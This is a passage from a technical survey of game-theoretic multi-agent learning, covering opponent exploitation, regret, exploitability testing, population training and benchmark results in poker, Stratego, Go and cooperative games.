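| A80 | 41 / 58 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 |
| S2298 | 17 / 62 | 33 / −2 | 31 / 57 |

The best responses lost on average, often heavily, to programs other than the one they were computed for. Even A60, a very weak program, beat every best response computed for a different opponent. The restricted Nash responses still came out ahead against the other programs, but they won less than the equilibrium strategy did, so they are worth using only when the opponent model has a fair chance of being right.

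An adaptive player can prepare several such responses in advance and choose among them during a match. Johanson and colleagues did this with responses to four programs, using a standard algorithm that favours the response that has earned the most so far but still tries the others. In 1,000-hand matches against two independently developed programs, a player choosing among restricted Nash responses won more than the equilibrium strategy, while one choosing among best responses did poorly.

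### Exploiting an opponent without risk

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies safe exploitation, which, unlike a restricted Nash response, accepts no risk over the match as a whole. Against every possible opponent, the player's expected total over T rounds must be at least T times the value of the game.

In the attacker and keeper game, this requirement rules out any adaptation. A keeper who mixes evenly concedes exactly 1/2 per shot on average, whatever the attacker does. Suppose the attacker's rule is to shoot low with a probability other than 2/3 after some sequence of shots. A keeper who knows this rule can mix evenly until that sequence occurs, choose the action that lowers the attacker's expected payoff below 1/2 on the next shot, and then mix evenly again. The attacker's expected total is then below T/2. The attacker cannot offset this loss with earlier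 gains, because the maximin strategy earns exactly 1/2 against both of the keeper's actions. Lucky goals don't count as gains, because the guarantee concerns expected payoffs.

Now suppose the keeper has a third action, diving early, which concedes a goal with probability 0.9 to either shot. The value of the game is still 1/2, since a good keeper never dives early. But whenever the keeper does so, the maximin attacker earns 0.4 more than the value, and it can risk these winnings later:

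1. The attacker starts with a budget of 0.
2. Before each shot, it chooses the strategy that does best against its model of the keeper, among those whose exploitability is no greater than the budget.
3. After the shot, it adds to the budget the expected payoff of that strategy against the keeper's actual action, minus 1/2.

Step 2 keeps the budget from becoming negative. The final budget equals the attacker's expected winnings minus T/2, so the guarantee holds for every sequence of keeper actions.

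After one early dive, the budget is 0.4 and the attacker can shoot low every time, a strategy with an exploitability of 0.25. If the keeper stays, the budget rises to 0.65. If the keeper comes out, it falls to 0.15, and the attacker may then move at most 60% of the way to the best response. Against a keeper who stays 80% of the time, the budget grows by 0.15 per shot on average while the attacker always shoots low. One mistake can therefore allow a long period of exploitation.

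This method depends on central training because the attacker has to know the payoffs and the value of the game. It must also see the keeper's actions. If the attacker overestimates its payoff against a common keeper action by 0.02, then over 100 shots it can credit itself with up to two goals it hasn't won. In large games, players usually have only an approximate equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, extend the idea to approximate equilibrium strategies. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) instead requires only that adapting to the opponent not make the strategy more exploitable, since any strategy computed for a large game is already somewhat exploitable.

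### When the model of the opponent is wrong

Central training can supply a starting model of the opponent before the first game against them. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm start from a precomputed equilibrium and combine it with the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions. They update the model and the best response to it throughout the match, and report that this exploits opponents effectively after a small number of interactions.

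For example, the attacker might represent the keeper's equilibrium strategy as ten imaginary shots, with the keeper staying for five of them. If the keeper then stays for 16 of the first 20 real shots, the estimated chance of staying is 21/30 = 0.7. This estimate is suitably cautious, but the best response to it is not, because the attacker is indifferent between the two shots only when the estimate is exactly 1/2. A single observation is therefore enough to make it choose one shot every time.

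A deceptive keeper can exploit this. Suppose the attacker shoots low whenever the estimate is at least 1/2 and lobs otherwise. The keeper comes out for the first shot, which is low and scores with probability 0.25. The estimate falls below 1/2, so the attacker lobs next, but the keeper stays and concedes nothing. The estimate is now 1/2 again, and the keeper repeats the pattern. The attacker scores with an average probability of 0.125, although its estimate of how often the keeper stays is nearly right throughout. The model fails because it treats the keeper's choices as independent of the attacker's.

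Even an honest opponent can be hard to model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested restricted Nash responses against Orange, a poker program that was slightly too aggressive. As they raised w, the responses won more against the model of Orange but eventually did much worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising w made the responses easier to exploit and less profitable.

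The source of the records also mattered. A million games of Orange playing itself were useless because Orange never reached many of the situations that a new opponent could create. In those situations the model had Orange match the current bet by default, and the response exploited this habit even though it did not come from Orange's actual play. Records of Orange against a program that never folded, and otherwise called or raised at random, worked much better. Cui and Du's coverage condition concerns the similar problem that even good records of normal play may not show what happens when a player departs from it.

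Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, replaces the single w with a separate probability for each information set. This probability is higher where the model is based on more observations. Suppose the attacker sets w = n/(n + 5) after n observed shots. If the keeper stays for four of the first five shots, w is 0.5, which is below 5/8, so the attacker keeps to the maximin strategy. After eight stays in ten shots, w is 0.67 and the attacker shoots low.

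*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that uses a set of possible opponent strategies instead of one estimate. With high probability, the set contains the true strategy and the player's expected payoff stays above the maximin payoff. If a keeper has stayed for 80 of 100 shots, a rough 95% interval for its chance of staying is 0.72 to 0.88. Always shooting low earns at least 0.61 against any keeper in that range. The calculation assumes that the keeper's strategy won't change, so it doesn't contradict the result that nothing can be gained safely.

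### Two ways to measure losses while learning

So far, the attacker has known the payoffs. If nobody could control a keeper during training, the attacker may have to learn them in real matches, where every miss counts. Let xₜ and yₜ be the two players' strategies in round t, u the learner's expected payoff and V the value of the game. Two measures are common:

- External regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy x against the same opponent play: maxₓ Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ).
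- Nash regret compares the learner with the value of the game: TV − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ).

Over 100 shots against a keeper who stays 80% of the time, the maximin attacker expects to score 50 goals, while an attacker who always shoots low expects 65. The maximin attacker therefore has a Nash regret of 0 and an external regret of 15. Nash regret never exceeds external regret, because external regret is measured against the best fixed strategy and the maximin strategy is one of the fixed strategies.

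External regret suits a player who wants to profit from a weak opponent with steady habits, while Nash regret suits one who wants to secure the value of the game against an opponent who may do anything. External regret can be misleading when the opponent adapts, because it assumes that the opponent would have played the same way against a different strategy. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) gives an example in rock-paper-scissors where an opponent can force external regret of order √T on a learner but loses a constant amount per round in doing so, which gives an opponent that wants to win no reason to play this way.

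An attacker who learned the payoff matrix in central training can have zero Nash regret from the first shot, but can still have external regret. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any 2 by 2 game with a single equilibrium in which both players mix, an opponent can force external regret of order √T even on a learner who knows the matrix exactly. If the keeper chooses at random with equal probability, no attacker can expect more than 50 goals from 100 shots. But by chance the keeper will have stayed somewhat more or less than half the time, so one of the two shots would have done better in hindsight. Always taking that shot would have scored, on average, about 3 more goals than the attacker did over 100 shots and about 30 more over 10,000.

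### An opponent can hide part of the game

A learner who doesn't know the matrix has to explore, and an uncontrolled opponent can prevent this. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, show that this defeats Thompson sampling, which works well when one learner controls both sides. In their example, the learner knows every payoff except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

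| | Opponent's action 1 | Opponent's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's action 1 | r | 0 |
| Learner's action 2 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose r is 1. The learner should always take action 1, which guarantees the game's value of 0. An opponent who knows r always takes action 2, so the learner never observes r. In half the rounds, Thompson sampling draws r = −1 and plays the maximin strategy for that value, which chooses each action half the time. The learner therefore takes action 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. Its expected loss is 250 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

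O'Donoghue and colleagues avoid this with a method based on upper confidence bounds (UCB). It adds a margin of error to every estimated payoff and plays the maximin strategy of the resulting optimistic matrix. In the example, it assumes that r is high and takes action 1. More generally, the learner overestimates the value of the game, so an opponent can hold the learner's earnings below that estimate only when they play pairs of actions whose payoffs are still uncertain. Playing those pairs gives the learner new data, which reduce the error in its estimates.

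For m and k actions, the Nash regret after T rounds is at most

1 + 2√(mkT ln(2mkT²)),

even if the opponent knows the learner's strategy in every round. In the attacker and keeper game, this bound allows a shortfall of about 0.18 goals per shot over 10,000 shots and about 0.02 over a million.

### Why an easy matrix still causes regret

Regret of order √T is the best possible guarantee across all games, but a learner might hope to do better in an easy one. Maiti and colleagues use the attacker and keeper matrix to show why common methods fail to do better, even though the game looks easy because its payoffs are far apart.

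Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, shifts probability towards actions that have earned more, but doesn't use the opponent's action to learn about the matrix. If the keeper mixes evenly, both shots earn 0.5, so Hedge uses each about half the time instead of shooting low two-thirds of the time. The keeper then raises the probability of staying slightly, to 1/2 + 1/(100√T). T shots are too few to detect the change, but the attacker loses √T/400 goals in total. That is 2.5 goals in a million shots, but the loss keeps growing with √T however easy the matrix is.

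Solving the estimated matrix before each shot doesn't help. Suppose the attacker's probability of shooting low is off by 0.5/√t on shot t. A keeper who always exploits the error gains 0.375/√t goals on that shot, or about 750 goals over a million shots. Maiti and colleagues prove that this method has regret of order √T even if the learner sees a noisy sample of the whole matrix after every round. UCB does no better, because it corrects its strategy too slowly. In their example, an opponent plays close to equilibrium for half the match and then exploits the remaining error. UCB's strategy moves by only about 1/T^1.5 per round, or about a billionth in a million-round match.

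Maiti and colleagues' own algorithm uses the opponent's actions to correct its strategy. It first collects enough data to place the equilibrium within a narrow range, then adjusts its strategy within that range in steps of order 1/T. In the attacker and keeper game, the attacker becomes slightly more likely to shoot low after the keeper stays and slightly more likely to lob after the keeper comes out. If the attacker shoots low too rarely, the keeper can gain only by staying, which raises the attacker's probability of shooting low. If the attacker shoots low too often, the keeper can gain only by coming out, which lowers that probability. In either case, any other keeper action gives the attacker at least the value of the game.

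The resulting Nash regret grows only like (log T)², multiplied by a constant that depends on the matrix. For a million rounds, (ln T)² is about 190 and √T is 1,000, though these figures leave out constants. The result holds for matrices of any size if the player sees a noisy sample of the whole matrix after each round. If the player sees only the outcome of the pair of actions played, the proof covers 2 by 2 games with a single equilibrium. In tests on games with up to 100 actions per player and up to 10 million rounds, the full-sample algorithm lost less than Hedge and repeated solving as the matches grew longer.

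The learner must see the opponent's actions to achieve this. Maiti and colleagues prove that a method that ignores those actions cannot do better than order √T, even if it sees a sample of the whole matrix every round.

### When the opponent's actions stay hidden

In a game with a single decision, a player can manage without seeing the opponent's actions. Tsallis-INF, which Ito and colleagues analysed, achieves external regret of order √T using only the player's own payoffs. Games with several steps are much harder, because the opponent's hidden actions also affect which state comes next.

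*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that external regret over K games of H steps each can be at least of order min{√(2ᴴK), K}. In the construction, the learner has to enter a secret code of H binary choices, and only the final reward shows whether the whole code was right. The opponent randomizes the intermediate states so that they reveal nothing about the code. With 20 steps there are about a million codes, and the learner needs on the order of a million games before its average regret starts to fall.

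Competing with the game's value is easier. Tian and colleagues run a separate learner at each state, which updates its strategy using the immediate payoff and an optimistic estimate of the next state's value. The method's Nash regret over K games is at most of order K^(2/3), regardless of how many actions the opponent has. For a million games, this bound is 10,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for a method that achieves √K.

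Such methods can react slowly to a change in the opponent's behaviour. Suppose an opponent causes no losses in a certain state for 990,000 games and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. An estimate based on the average over all games never rises above 0.01, so the estimates passed back to earlier decisions during those 10,000 games add up to at most 100, while the actual loss is 10,000. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proves that √K regret over K games is achievable against any opponent. Its algorithm keeps a large set of candidate predictions for the values of all states and checks them against the results of whole games. With 10 states, 5 steps and 1,000 games, the bound on the number of candidates is about 10³⁷, so the proof shows that the games provide enough data to achieve this regret,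 but the algorithm isn't yet practical.

Their guarantee also applies to a more demanding measure, empirical Nash-value regret, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. It compares the learner's results with the value of a game in which the opponent may use only the strategies it actually played. Suppose a keeper stays with probability 0.7 in half the matches and 0.9 in the rest. The ordinary value is 0.5, and the best fixed strategy earns 0.65. If the keeper could choose only between those two strategies, always shooting low would guarantee 0.6, which is the new benchmark. Meeting it requires exploiting an opponent whose habits vary within limits. But if the keeper stays less than half the time in even one match, the benchmark drops to 0.5.

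In some games, the learner needs less information about payoffs. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which swapping the players' actions in any state reverses the payoff's sign. A learner who sees the opponent's actions but no payoffs can copy those actions so that each pair of actions occurs about as often as its reverse. The payoffs then cancel out, and the learner's average payoff approaches the game's value of 0. Copying doesn't work for the attacker, whose actions differ from the keeper's.

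### Learning from replays

Hidden information makes learning harder still. In poker, the learner may see neither the opponent's cards nor the reasons for a bet. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) prove that if the opponent's observations and actions stay hidden, even competing with the value can take exponentially many games. This is true even if the opponent's strategy is fixed and the learner knows it.

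The result changes if each game is followed by a replay from the opponent's side, as many video games allow. The learner then has the joint data of central training, but no control over the opponent. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin's algorithm uses the replays as follows:

1. Keep every model of the game that explains the recorded games almost as well as the best one.
2. Calculate the maximin value of each remaining model and choose the model with the highest.
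3. Play that model's maximin strategy in the next game, then add the replay to the records.

The learner can compare the models without knowing the opponent's strategy. That strategy contributes the same factor to the probability of a recorded game under every model, so the factor cancels out.

After k games, regret against the game's value is at most of order √k, with a factor that depends on the size of the game. The proof assumes that the players' combined observations at each step contain enough information to distinguish the hidden states. If distinguishing them takes several steps of observations, low regret is impossible in general, even for a learner who sees everything the opponent sees and does. The algorithm also takes too much computation for large games because it has to solve every plausible model.

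## Testing and repairing a strategy before it meets new opponents

Solving a small linear program for a maximin strategy also proves the strategy's worst-case payoff. Self-play training gives no such proof for a neural network, so the designer has to test it. If the game is small enough, a program can calculate the strategy's exploitability exactly. Otherwise the designer can train an opponent against it, pair it with players from separate training runs, and finally let people play against it.

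### Calculating exploitability exactly

To calculate exploitability, a program holds the strategy fixed and finds the opponent's best response by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, it picks the action with the highest average payoff for the opponent, weighting each possible position by its probability given the fixed strategy and chance. Suppose a trained attacker shoots low 60% of the time, and scores with probability 0.45 if the keeper stays and 0.55 if the keeper comes out. The keeper's best response is to stay, so the attacker's exploitability is 0.05.

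Published figures are not always comparable, because researchers use the same word for several measures. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports the Nash gap, which is the sum of both players' possible gains. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports their average. If the attacker above plays against a keeper who mixes evenly, the first measure is 0.05 and the second is 0.025.

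Fan and Farina tested VRPO, a version of PPO with a different centralized critic, on three games: versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, and a bluffing game with dice. Each game has 23 to 52 million information sets, and they calculated exact figures for all three. PPO normally judges a decision partly by what happened afterwards, including the players' later random choices. In a single-player problem that randomness mostly fades as training goes on, but players in a mixed equilibrium keep randomizing. Suppose the attacker runs on and both players then use their equilibrium strategies. Running on is always worth 0.5, but the estimates of its value are noisy because the attacker sometimes lobs a keeper who comes out, which is worth 1, and sometimes one who stays, which is worth 0.

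VRPO's critic sees the full state during training and estimates the value of every action, so the learner can average over the later choices. In all three games, VRPO lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with four tuned alternatives, including MAPPO and MMD, and used about 5% more computation. Measuring exploitability in the same way is infeasible for *dou dizhu*, which has at least 10⁵³ information sets.

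### Training an opponent against the frozen strategy

In a larger game, the designer can freeze the strategy and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. The frozen strategy is part of the environment, so training the opponent is an ordinary single-agent problem. The amount by which the strategy's average payoff against this opponent falls below the value of the game is an estimate of its exploitability.

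This estimate is only a lower bound. Exploitability is defined by the worst opponent, and training may find one that is less damaging. If x is the frozen strategy, V the value of the game and ŷ the trained opponent, then

V − u(x, ŷ) ≤ V − min u(x, y),

because the minimum runs over all opponent strategies y, including ŷ. Suppose the attacker always lobs, which has exploitability 0.5. A keeper who has learned to stay only 60% of the time concedes a goal with probability 0.4, so the test reports 0.1. A keeper who has learned nothing useful and comes out 70% of the time concedes 0.7, and the test reports −0.2.

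Kubíček and colleagues trained PPO opponents against strategies for a sequential version of Blotto, a game of dividing limited forces between battlefields. Some of the resulting exploitability estimates were negative, although true exploitability can't be. In poker they also used a standard attacker called the local best response. It tracks which cards the frozen strategy could be holding and picks the action that would earn the most if both players only checked or called from then on. That assumption is usually false, so the attacker may lose to a strategy that a better opponent could still beat.

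A designer can raise the lower bound by training the attacker longer, starting several attackers from different seeds, or letting the attacker see the frozen strategy's probabilities. A large estimate proves that the strategy is weak. The strategy may still be weak when the estimate is small, because the attackers may all have been too weak to exploit it, no matter how many were tried.

### Policies that depend on their training partner

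Testing with players from separate training runs takes less computation, since the designer often has several runs already. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this way how far policies depend on the particular partner they trained with. They repeated a two-player experiment several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and recorded their combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes.

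In the resulting table, the diagonal holds pairs that trained together and the other cells hold pairs of strangers. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

(D − O)/D.

Lanctot and colleagues call the underlying problem joint policy correlation. They tested agents that learned independently, mainly in laser tag on a grid. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind, and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In a second game the agents gather apples, and in a third both earn a point when both reach their destinations.

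| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The losses in laser tag cannot come from a difference in method or experience, because the unfamiliar players were trained in the same way. The policies had adapted to the habits of one particular player. The problem was worse on the larger map, where the agents saw less of the game, and almost absent in the two games that needed little coordination. Laser tag isn't zero-sum, because a tagged player loses no points, so the losses do not measure exploitability. But they show that a good score against a training partner may be a poor predictor of the score against any other player.

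### Growing a population from a payoff table

The remedy that Lanctot and colleagues propose is to train against a mixture of many policies. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats whole policies as the actions of a smaller game:

1. Start with one or more policies for each player.
2. Play every combination of policies in a simulator and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Calculate a mixture of policies for each player from this table, for example an equilibrium.
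4. For each player, train a new policy as a best response to the opponents' mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

The table requires central training because one learner has to supply the policies on both sides. It also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 combinations for two players and 1,000 for three.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, both players might start with a policy that always plays rock. The only possible mixture is then rock, and its best response is paper. After the first step, the table has two rows and two columns, and its equilibrium is to play paper every time, since paper beats rock. The best response to that is scissors. After the second step, the population contains all three moves, and the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response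 gains anything against that mixture, so the method stops.

| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Its exploitability | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock and paper | Always paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three moves | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The first step improved the population but didn't make its equilibrium any safer. A mixture of one-third rock and two-thirds paper would lose at most 1/3 on average, but you can't see this from the smaller game because it leaves out scissors.

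Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version with a fixed number of levels, in which each level trains against a mixture of the policies available so far. With ten levels, the loss in laser tag from pairing agents that had not trained together fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. On the largest map, these pairs scored 15.90 instead of 5.71, while training partners scored slightly less than before, at 18.72. Five levels did almost as well there, with a loss of 15.6%, but with three levels the loss was 24.6%. This gain in generality reduced training partners' scores more in the game of reaching destinations, from 108.73 to 90.15.

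In Leduc poker, the population methods improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average of its past strategies, but fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. The populations earned more against fixed, weaker opponents because they had practised responding to flawed strategies, but this practice did not bring them as close to an equilibrium.

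#### Choosing which policy to add

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that PSRO can be very slow when it calculates the mixture from the current payoff table alone. They prove that for any rule that does this, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In a game with 100 strategies whose equilibrium uses only one, that can mean 99 additions, while a rule with access to the full game would need at most three.

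Their own method, Global PSRO, scores each candidate response by the population exploitability that would result from adding it, the measure in the last column of the table above. In each round, the method takes one mixture from an ordinary PSRO rule, draws several others at random, and trains a response to each. It provisionally adds each response to the population and estimates the resulting exploitability by repeatedly adjusting the mixture over the enlarged population while a second learner trains to beat that mixture. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that the second learner found.

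In rock-paper-scissors, the only candidate in the first round is paper. The safest mixture of rock and paper then loses an average of 1/3 against either paper or scissors, so the second learner may find either one. If it finds scissors, the population has all three moves after one round.

Training separate networks for every candidate would take too much computation, so one network receives the mixture as an input and produces all the responses. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with 13 others on 13-card Goofspiel, giving each the same number of simulated moves. The table shows the estimated population exploitability for some of these methods. NeuPL also uses one network for a whole population, and Anytime PSRO responds to the population's least exploitable mixture.

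| Method | After 19.2 million moves | After 153.6 million moves |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| Best version of NeuPL | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with the table's equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |

Choosing candidates at random removed much of the benefit in smaller games, so most of the gain comes from the selection step. Ordinary PSRO did slightly better in Kuhn poker, a tiny game. The Goofspiel figures are estimates based on trained opponents, and the best method's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 partway through training before falling again. The proof that the method reaches an equilibrium assumes exact best responses, which neural networks don't provide.

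### From leagues to self-play in video games and Stratego

The best-known large population was the league behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main agents trained against current and past members of the league, while agents called exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in them. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Kubíček and colleagues note that population methods often need hundreds of best responses, and that training these is the bottleneck. In their sequential games, a single regularized strategy matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples.

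Several of the strongest recent systems therefore use self-play without a league. The Generals.io agent by Straka and colleagues trained for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players and came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, where it could not choose its opponents.

DeepNash's results at Stratego show how much the conditions of a match matter. It won 42 of its 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed. They had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players.

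Ataraxos faced a harder test against Pim Niemeijer, who could prepare between games and received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. At the 2025 world championship, it then won 38 of 40 games against visitors. Its training took about 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 in computing, compared with 5.5 billion games and an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

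Ataraxos also searches before each move. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible continuations, then adjusts its choice. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1,733. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks of the simulated opponent, which was a copy of the program itself, and other opponents didn't share those quirks.

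A version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, played three of the four top-ranked players. Without search, it beat them 29–17, 36–12 and 26–21, excluding draws. The third, Niemeijer, then played the version with search and lost 31–14, despite having already played 50 games against the same distribution of starting positions.

In *dou dizhu*, VRPO beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per game, and Ataraxos beat it by 0.199 ± 0.015. Each deal was played from both sides, which removes much of the luck.

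### Poker scores and the mistakes they miss

Researchers usually test programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Slumbot, which won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, or the stronger GTO Wizard AI. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) opened GTO Wizard AI to other researchers. That program trained by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and calculates its strategy during play. The benchmark corrects scores for luck, so it needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

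*PokerSkill* (2026) describes a way to give language models detailed written poker rules, without further training or a program that solves the game. The table gives all results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Strong professionals win about 50 of these per hand against their usual opponents. MMPO, by Kubíček and colleagues, is a program that chooses bet sizes from a continuous range.

| Player | Opponent | Score |
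|---|---|---|
| GTO Wizard AI | Slumbot | 194 ± 41 |
| VRPO | Slumbot | 33 ± 19 |
| MMPO | Slumbot | 13.5 ± 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | GTO Wizard AI | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | GTO Wizard AI | −80 ± 29 |
| GPT-5.3 without added rules | GTO Wizard AI | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-4 without added rules | GTO Wizard AI | −1,362 ± 256 |

VRPO trained for about 63 hours on four graphics processors, and MMPO trained for four days on one. Neither searches during play. VRPO played a million hands against Slumbot and MMPO played 900,000, but the uncertainty is still large. Fan and Farina do not call VRPO's result a decisive win, and MMPO's score is compatible with a small loss.

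With PokerSkill, both language models in the table lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but this doesn't show that they are less exploitable. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake: taking an action that earns less against an equilibrium strategy, and using the right actions with the wrong frequencies. A fixed equilibrium opponent punishes only the first kind.

In the attacker and keeper game, always lobbing is a mistake of the second kind. Against a keeper who mixes evenly, it scores as often as the maximin strategy, so no number of shots could tell the two apart. The near-post shot from the earlier example is a mistake of the first kind, and testing against the same keeper would reveal it because it scores less often.

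GPT-5.3 made mistakes of both kinds. It misread whether its two cards were the same suit in about 2% of hands. It also re-raised before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to every such re-raise. GTO Wizard AI never took advantage of this pattern because it does not adapt to its opponents.

A weak familiar opponent can make a strategy look better than it is. In penalty kicks, always shooting low can work well against a keeper who is bad at stopping low shots, then fail against a new one. A match result only shows how a strategy did against one opponent's strategy, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which depends on opponents the strategy may never have faced.

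### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is the clearest case of a program that beat every familiar opponent and still had a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman.

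The attacker could play unlimited games against the frozen copy, and during its own search it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It didn't need to examine or change the network's weights. Niemeijer, by comparison, had only 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos and no copy to practise on.

The attacker was not a good Go player in general. It led KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to recognize the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack also sometimes worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

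Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomize. KataGo had this weakness because self-play had produced too few positions of this kind for the network to learn their value, not because it chose actions with the wrong probabilities.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first added hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced the network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The defences partly protected against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first defended program, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

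Retraining against a known attacker therefore blocks one attack, and the designer has to train a new attacker to find out whether others still work. The repeated failures of KataGo's defences also matter for PSRO, which relies on the same cycle of attack and response. PSRO's guarantee requires exact best responses and may need a very large population, whereas each KataGo defence covered only a small fraction of the ways to build a ring.

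### Unfamiliar teammates

A team faces a similar problem when its members trained separately, even though nobody is trying to exploit them. Many tasks have several equally good solutions, and each training run may settle on a different one. These solutions act as conventions, which work only if all team members follow the same one.

Suppose ten pairs of drivers learn to pass each other on the narrow road, five pairs by swerving left and five by swerving right. Each driver gets a perfect score of 1 with its training partner. There are 90 ways to match the first driver from one pair with the second driver from another. In 40 of them the drivers swerve the same way and pass, and in the other 50 they collide. The average score is 0.44, so the loss on the test by Lanctot and colleagues is 56%.

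Scores from team games often don't measure how well a program would play with a stranger. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos set a record for the game as researchers usually play it, averaging between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25, depending on the number of players. But all the players in each game used the same trained networks, and a hint that means "play this card" in one team might mean "keep it" in another.

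Training with a varied population makes a policy less dependent on one partner, as the laser-tag results showed. If the same designer supplies all the agents, installing policies from a single training run is simpler. Even then, the agents may fail to coordinate in situations that were rare in training.

#### Looking for disagreement before running a test

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) introduced DisQ, a method for finding such situations. It works for agents that each estimate the future reward of their own actions. Since all the agents receive the same reward, their highest estimates in any situation should be roughly equal. If one agent's highest estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is wrong about what the team will do.

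Each test has a chosen starting state, such as a particular arrangement of agents and obstacles. DisQ calculates each agent's highest estimate in that state and runs the episode only if the estimates differ by more than a set threshold. This check needs one calculation per agent and no simulation, so a designer can discard many starting states quickly. Another program proposes the states, either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the states that gave the worst results.

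Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold taken from ordinary runs. One version sets the threshold two standard deviations below the average, so if the average reward is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, any episode below 70 fails. They tested DisQ in four environments, with agents that shared one network and agents that each had their own. In most of these combinations, DisQ exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm without the check.

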